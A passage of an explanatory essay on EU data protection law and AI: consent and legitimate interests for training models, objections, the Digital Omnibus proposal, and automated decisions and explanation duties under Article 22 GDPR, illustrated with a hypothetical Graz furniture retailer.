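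A hospital could ask patients for broad consent at the start. Recital 33 GDPR allows consent to whole areas of research when nobody can yet specify the purpose, but the authors point out that the EDPB reads this more strictly for health data. They propose asking patients again for each new study. A patient would read about the study in a web application and answer yes or no to each use of the data.

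The system stores the blank form on a distributed file network and the answers on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that is almost impossible to alter. An entry might contain "Q1 YES, Q2 YES, Q3 NO" and the code of the patient's digital wallet. A separate encrypted database links each wallet to a patient. To withdraw consent, the patient adds a new entry that overrides the old one. If the patient wants the data erased, the hospital deletes the link between name and wallet. The authors argue that erasure under the GDPR doesn't require physically destroying the data, provided nobody can restore the link without disproportionate effort.

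Asking patients about each study is better than having them sign one vague consent form, but the blockchain seems a poor choice for recording their answers. A patient who uses the same wallet elsewhere might be identifiable without the hospital's database, and the entries would remain public. An ordinary database with a secure log could record the same choices and let the hospital delete them. The authors discuss erasing only the consent records, and don't say what should happen to a model already trained on a patient's data when that patient withdraws. They report no trial with patients, so it isn't clear how many would keep answering.

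The paper's conclusion states that nobody can use patients' data without consent, although its legal section correctly calls consent one of several possible bases. Consent may well be the best basis for a study in regular contact with its patients. Even then, researchers must check whether patients who consent differ from those who refuse.

In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* (2024), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, Forgó and the political scientist Barbara Prainsack argue that the AI Act accounts for risks but not benefits, and so could hold back new technology while failing to protect the public. The criticism applies less to the GDPR, where a project's benefits can count in the balancing of legitimate interests, so a tool that detects cancer earlier has a stronger case than one that increases furniture sales.

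### Legitimate interests instead of consent

The retailer could ask all 80,000 customers to let it use their data for training. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, so the retailer couldn't make it a condition of buying a sofa. Many customers wouldn't reply, and those who pay late would have good reason to refuse, so a model trained on the rest would learn little about late payment.

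Legitimate interests avoid this problem because the retailer can include everyone who doesn't object. In return, it has to justify the processing itself, in three steps that the CJEU has confirmed several times:

1. The interest must be legitimate. Avoiding unpaid bills qualifies, since the Court accepted in October 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association, that a purely commercial interest can be enough.
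2. The processing must be necessary. If the retailer could reduce its losses just as well by limiting the value of a first order on invoice, it wouldn't need the model.
3. The customers' interests must not override the retailer's. This depends on what customers could expect, how sensitive the data are, what the model will do to them and what protection they have.

The van-planning model passes easily. The late-payment model is much harder to justify, even for new customers whom the retailer informs from the start, because it may deny people a way to pay. Better safeguards, such as using only payment dates and order values, would help. For the old records, the retailer would first have to pass the compatibility test.

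In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and use AI models, but they must go through the three steps for each case and consider whether they could use less personal data. They can strengthen their case by pseudonymising the data, for instance, or by leaving time between collection and training so that people can object.

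In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to a much larger project, Meta's plan to train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. A consumer organisation asked the court to stop the plan, but the court refused. It saw no equally effective and less intrusive alternative, and took into account that Meta removed some identifying details and let users object. According to GDD's *49. DAFTA*, a report on a data protection conference, a panellist named Sohm thought the court had created legal certainty in a pragmatic way.

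The Cologne court ruled in urgent proceedings, so "legal certainty" overstates what its decision provides. Its treatment of sensitive data is especially doubtful. The court read Article 9 narrowly, so that scattered remarks about health or politics didn't block the training. But in 2023, in another case involving Meta, the CJEU had held that the ban on processing sensitive data covers a whole data set collected in bulk if it contains even one sensitive item that can't be separated out and no exception applies. The Graz retailer shouldn't rely on the Cologne decision to keep service notes in its training data, and it can easily leave them out.

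### Objecting before and after training

Anyone whose data a company processes on the basis of legitimate interests can object under Article 21 GDPR, the subject of Forgó's 2017 commentary. The article requires the person to give reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop processing the data, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. The person can demand that the company restrict its use of the data while it examines the objection. A person who objects to direct marketing does not have to give reasons, and the company must always stop using their data for that purpose.

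An objection is most effective before training. Suppose a customer tells the retailer that she paid late for two years because of a violent former partner, and doesn't want a model trained on her records from that period. The retailer would find it hard to show a compelling need for one customer's records among 80,000, and it can remove them in minutes, before they are used in training. The EDPB suggests that developers let people opt out before training without giving a reason, which goes further than Article 21 requires.

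After training, the retailer can still delete her records from the training set, so that the next version of the model won't use them. The objection doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. Whether she can demand changes to the existing model depends on whether it contains personal data. Some models do, such as a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by comparing a new order with stored past orders, including hers, but a small formula with twenty weights probably contains nothing about her.

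Opinion 28/2024 sets a demanding standard for models in between. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract those data or obtain them through queries. If the model fails, a successful objection may require the company to retrain it or otherwise remove the customer's influence. A filter that blocks certain outputs reduces the harm but leaves the data in the model.

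The customer can also object when the retailer applies the model to her next order. This is a separate use of her data, and her objection can succeed even if the model itself is anonymous.

The EDPB considers that the authorities may order a company to erase the training data, or even the model, if the original training was unlawful. However, the unlawful training shouldn't affect later use of a model that the company has truly anonymised.

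### The Digital Omnibus proposal

The EU may soon add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The Commission's Digital Omnibus included two regulations (Yang-Jacobi 2026, *Die DSGVO im Omnibus*). The one amending the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, while the one that would amend the GDPR is still only a proposal.

The GDPR proposal would add an article on AI, numbered 88c in the Commission's draft and 88bis in the member states' negotiating text. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed. The member states rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

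Supporters want clearer rules and lower costs. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects the package to "boost competitiveness and innovation". The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, welcomes in principle the attempt to resolve the specific problems of AI training. The DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, says the reform doesn't go far enough because the GDPR remains unsuitable for small and medium-sized companies.

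The privacy organisation noyb makes the sharpest criticism. In *AI* (2026), it calls the plan "digital expropriation" because it would also cover decades-old data and people who have never been customers of an AI company. noyb argues that the text assumes an overriding legitimate interest, and that its references to existing duties and to Article 21 add no protection. If noyb is right, the member states have weakened the Commission's draft, which listed an unconditional right to object among the safeguards.

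noyb may overstate how automatic the permission would be. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. If courts continue to apply all three steps, the change would mostly confirm the approach of the EDPB and the Cologne court. If they read the new article as deciding the third step in advance, it would favour developers heavily.

Another dispute concerns sensitive data, which the proposal would allow in AI training under certain safeguards. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, sees no need for this and considers the current rules sufficient for AI companies too. Even Lokke Moerel, who in 2016 had wanted to abandon purpose limitation, argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solved, White reports.

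Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position. Germany's reported objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote doesn't show that it opposes the article on AI. A search found no comment by Forgó on the proposal, but it didn't cover his podcast, *Ars Boni*.

The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that. Its political camps were still far apart in early October 2026, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. A retailer that wants to train its model this winter must therefore carry out the three-step test under existing law and record the result.

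## Automated decisions and the duty to explain them

Suppose the Graz retailer has trained its late-payment model lawfully and now connects it to the web shop. A customer puts a sofa in the basket, the model calculates a score, and the shop automatically removes the option to pay by invoice. Article 22 GDPR restricts such automated decisions. Calculating the score is also profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how reliable they are.

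Outside his article-by-article commentaries, Forgó has published little on automated decisions. In a four-page essay, *In technology, whatever can be done, will be done?* (2020), he asks whether data protection law limits the use of AI, and where, but the essay's catalogue entry doesn't give his answer. His article *Zur Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz, auch in der Strafverfolgung* (2022) is about the draft AI Act. According to its abstract, the draft's rules, exceptions and counter-exceptions hide conflicts between fundamental rights that urgently need clarification. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar structure, but the abstract doesn't mention it.

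Stefanie Hänold, Forgó's co-author on purpose limitation, wrote a chapter on profiling for *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law* (2018), which he co-edited. She is concerned that automated evaluation treats people as passive objects and judges them by the group it puts them in, and she finds gaps in the GDPR's protection. There is no evidence of whether Forgó shares these views. Court rulings are a better guide than her chapter to the meaning of Article 22.

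### When Article 22 applies

There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the CJEU first interpreted these conditions in 2023. The case is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

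In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency that calculated it wouldn't be making the decision, and the bank making the decision generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

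The court didn't say how strong the influence must be. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but it is less clear whether the influence is strong enough when a lender overrules a third of low scores. This question doesn't arise for the Graz retailer, because it both calculates the score and acts on it. If it bought scores from an agency and followed them automatically, the agency would also be making a decision under Article 22.

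In Austria, a person can demand an explanation only if a decision has actually affected them. In June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, decided the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company's system could automatically refuse to let customers with a bad score buy on invoice or by instalments. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order because it considered the possibility of an automatic refusal sufficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling because the lower court hadn't established that anyone had made a decision about him.

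This follows the wording of the law, but a customer who never sees the invoice option may not know that a computer removed it. They can still demand a copy of their personal data, including the score, but may first have to ask the shop whether it used the score against them.

It is less certain whether losing the invoice option is significant enough. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, and an invoice is a small, short loan. But a customer who can pay by card can still buy the sofa. Someone who can't pay €1,800 at once may well be unable to buy it, so the retailer should assume that Article 22 applies.

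### When a person has the last word

The retailer could avoid Article 22 if an employee actually made the decision. Austria's test case is AMAS, better known as the AMS algorithm, which the public employment service (AMS) built to estimate job seekers' prospects. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, the service wanted to make its counselling more efficient.

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes how AMAS used nine kinds of data, including age, gender, health impairments and care responsibilities, to sort people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. People in the middle group could get every support measure. Those in the lowest group could get 90 to 95% of the measures, but not expensive specialised training.

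The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. A lower court lifted the ban that December, but two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) overturned the lower court's decision and applied *SCHUFA* to the case. Under the service's rules, advisers were to use the result as a starting point for a conversation and had the final say. If a job seeker disagreed with the adviser about their prospects, the adviser had to record the disagreement.

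In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found advisers kept full authority to decide, so the system wasn't making prohibited automated decisions. Advisers always interviewed the job seeker first, and their training covered matters the model ignored, such as debts and housing. The software couldn't overwrite advisers' corrections, and offices monitored how often they made them.

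The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation. The court found no indication that advisers would do so against their instructions. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because instructions and training are poor evidence of what an adviser does with ten minutes per client. AMAS never got beyond a pilot, and neither report gives figures on how often advisers departed from the score.

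VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the employment service won its case too late, because it had already had to delete all the AMAS data and the project is over. Searches found no comment by Forgó on the algorithm.

The Graz retailer can still learn from the case. If an employee confirms 400 refusals a day and never changes one, the model is in effect making the decisions. The employee needs time, access to the customer's history and authority to approve an order despite a low score. The retailer should also record how often employees do so, because that record would be the best evidence in a dispute.

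### Exceptions and safeguards

Where Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision even if the customer never complains, unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests, the most promising basis for training the model, isn't among them. The retailer may decide automatically only if:

- the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the customer
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards
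- the customer has given explicit consent

The first exception probably doesn't help, because the retailer can take card payment for the sofa, and an employee could check the orders that the model would refuse.

The second requires a specific law. In *SCHUFA*, the German court doubted that the federal data protection act was enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but added that a national law can't override the GDPR's principles or the need for a lawful basis.

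Explicit consent seems the most realistic option. The shop could let customers choose between an instant automated check and a check by an employee the next day. Without the employee check, consent would hardly be free.

For decisions based on a contract or consent, the retailer must at least let customers get an employee to intervene, express their own view and contest the result. Recital 71 also calls for appropriate statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. Article 22(4) bars the use of special categories of data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires it for reasons of substantial public interest. The retailer should therefore leave the service note about chemotherapy out of the score.

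The Commission's draft Digital Omnibus would relax the contract exception by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. That second change would matter less, because the CJEU already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

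Under the draft, the retailer would no longer lose the argument merely because an employee could check the orders, but it would still have to show that a credit check was necessary for the contract. The change isn't law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### What an explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the individual result. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law*, Paal (2022) thought general information about how the technology works should be enough, because some AI processes may be inexplicable.

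The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) decided otherwise. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, despite the rating.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data, because she needed to understand the reasons for the decision to contest it. An operator must explain even a complex system concisely and intelligibly, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

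A simple score shows the difference. Suppose the Graz retailer starts every customer with 60 points. It adds 5 for each full year as a customer, up to 20, and subtracts 12 for each bill paid late in the past two years and 10 if the order exceeds €1,500. Customers with at least 50 points may pay on invoice. Someone who has been a customer for two years, has paid two bills late in that time and orders a sofa for €1,800 gets 60 + 10 − 24 − 10 = 36 points.

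"We assessed your data using a recognised statistical method" would clearly fail because it doesn't name the data or give a reason. Sending the customer the formula "S = 60 + 5y − 12b − 10v" would be accurate but useless to most people. The Court objected to *complex* formulas, so this one might pass if the retailer explained the letters.

A sufficient answer could read: "You can't pay for this order on invoice because you paid two bills late in the past two years and the order exceeds €1,500. Your two years as a customer counted in your favour. We would have accepted this order if you had paid every bill on time, or an order of up to €1,500 if you had paid only one late."

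The last two sentences follow the Court's suggestion to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This also works for a model with thousands of parameters, because the retailer can change the inputs and run the model again. However, a company can choose a convenient example. If the retailer mentioned only the late bills, the customer wouldn't learn that the price of the sofa counted too. The explanation should also name the other data used.

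The retailer may worry that competitors will copy its score or that customers will learn to manipulate it. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria's data protection act generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

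An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have helped her check whether the explanation was true. The CJEU didn't make such disclosure a general requirement. Customers can verify the data about themselves but may need an authority or court to check the calculation. This is a weakness when a company's explanation contradicts its result.

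### Information that companies must provide unasked

Customers should be able to learn that a score exists before they are refused. Article 13 requires the retailer to inform them when it collects data from them. Article 14 covers data from other sources and, as the CJEU has confirmed, data that a company generates itself. Both articles require companies to disclose automated decisions under Article 22, the logic involved and the likely consequences. The retailer can list the four elements of its score in its privacy notice, but it can explain a result of 36 points only after calculating it.

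Article 14 is especially relevant to scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. Suppose the retailer copies 200,000 posts from a furniture forum to train a program that sorts complaints. Posts with usernames or personal stories can be personal data. The retailer would normally have to tell the people who wrote them, within a month, where it got their data, why it uses the data and on what lawful basis, but it has no addresses for most of these people.

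Article 14(5)(b) waives this duty if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Paal reads the exemption as a balancing test that weighs the company's effort against the effects on people's rights and the risks to them. The retailer has a good case for the exemption if its program only sorts complaints. If it instead used the posts to judge whether particular customers pay their bills, the effort of contacting them would be much easier to justify. In 2024, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT accepted that the exemption could cover scraping, provided the developer meets all its conditions.

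Those conditions include protecting the people concerned and making the information public, for example on a website. Paal adds that a company should be allowed to describe its sources in general terms when an analysis combines data from many origins. The exemption doesn't provide a lawful basis for scraping, doesn't apply to requests under Article 15, and doesn't release the retailer from informing its own customers under Article 13.

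### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a company or authority makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

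The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. A customer whom the retailer's software rejects automatically would use the GDPR, while one rejected by an employee who consulted an AI score could use Article 86. In other respects Article 86 is narrower than Article 22 GDPR. If staff wrote the retailer's points table by hand, it probably isn't an AI system, but Article 22 still covers it.

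The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it is doubtful whether customers can rely on it before then.
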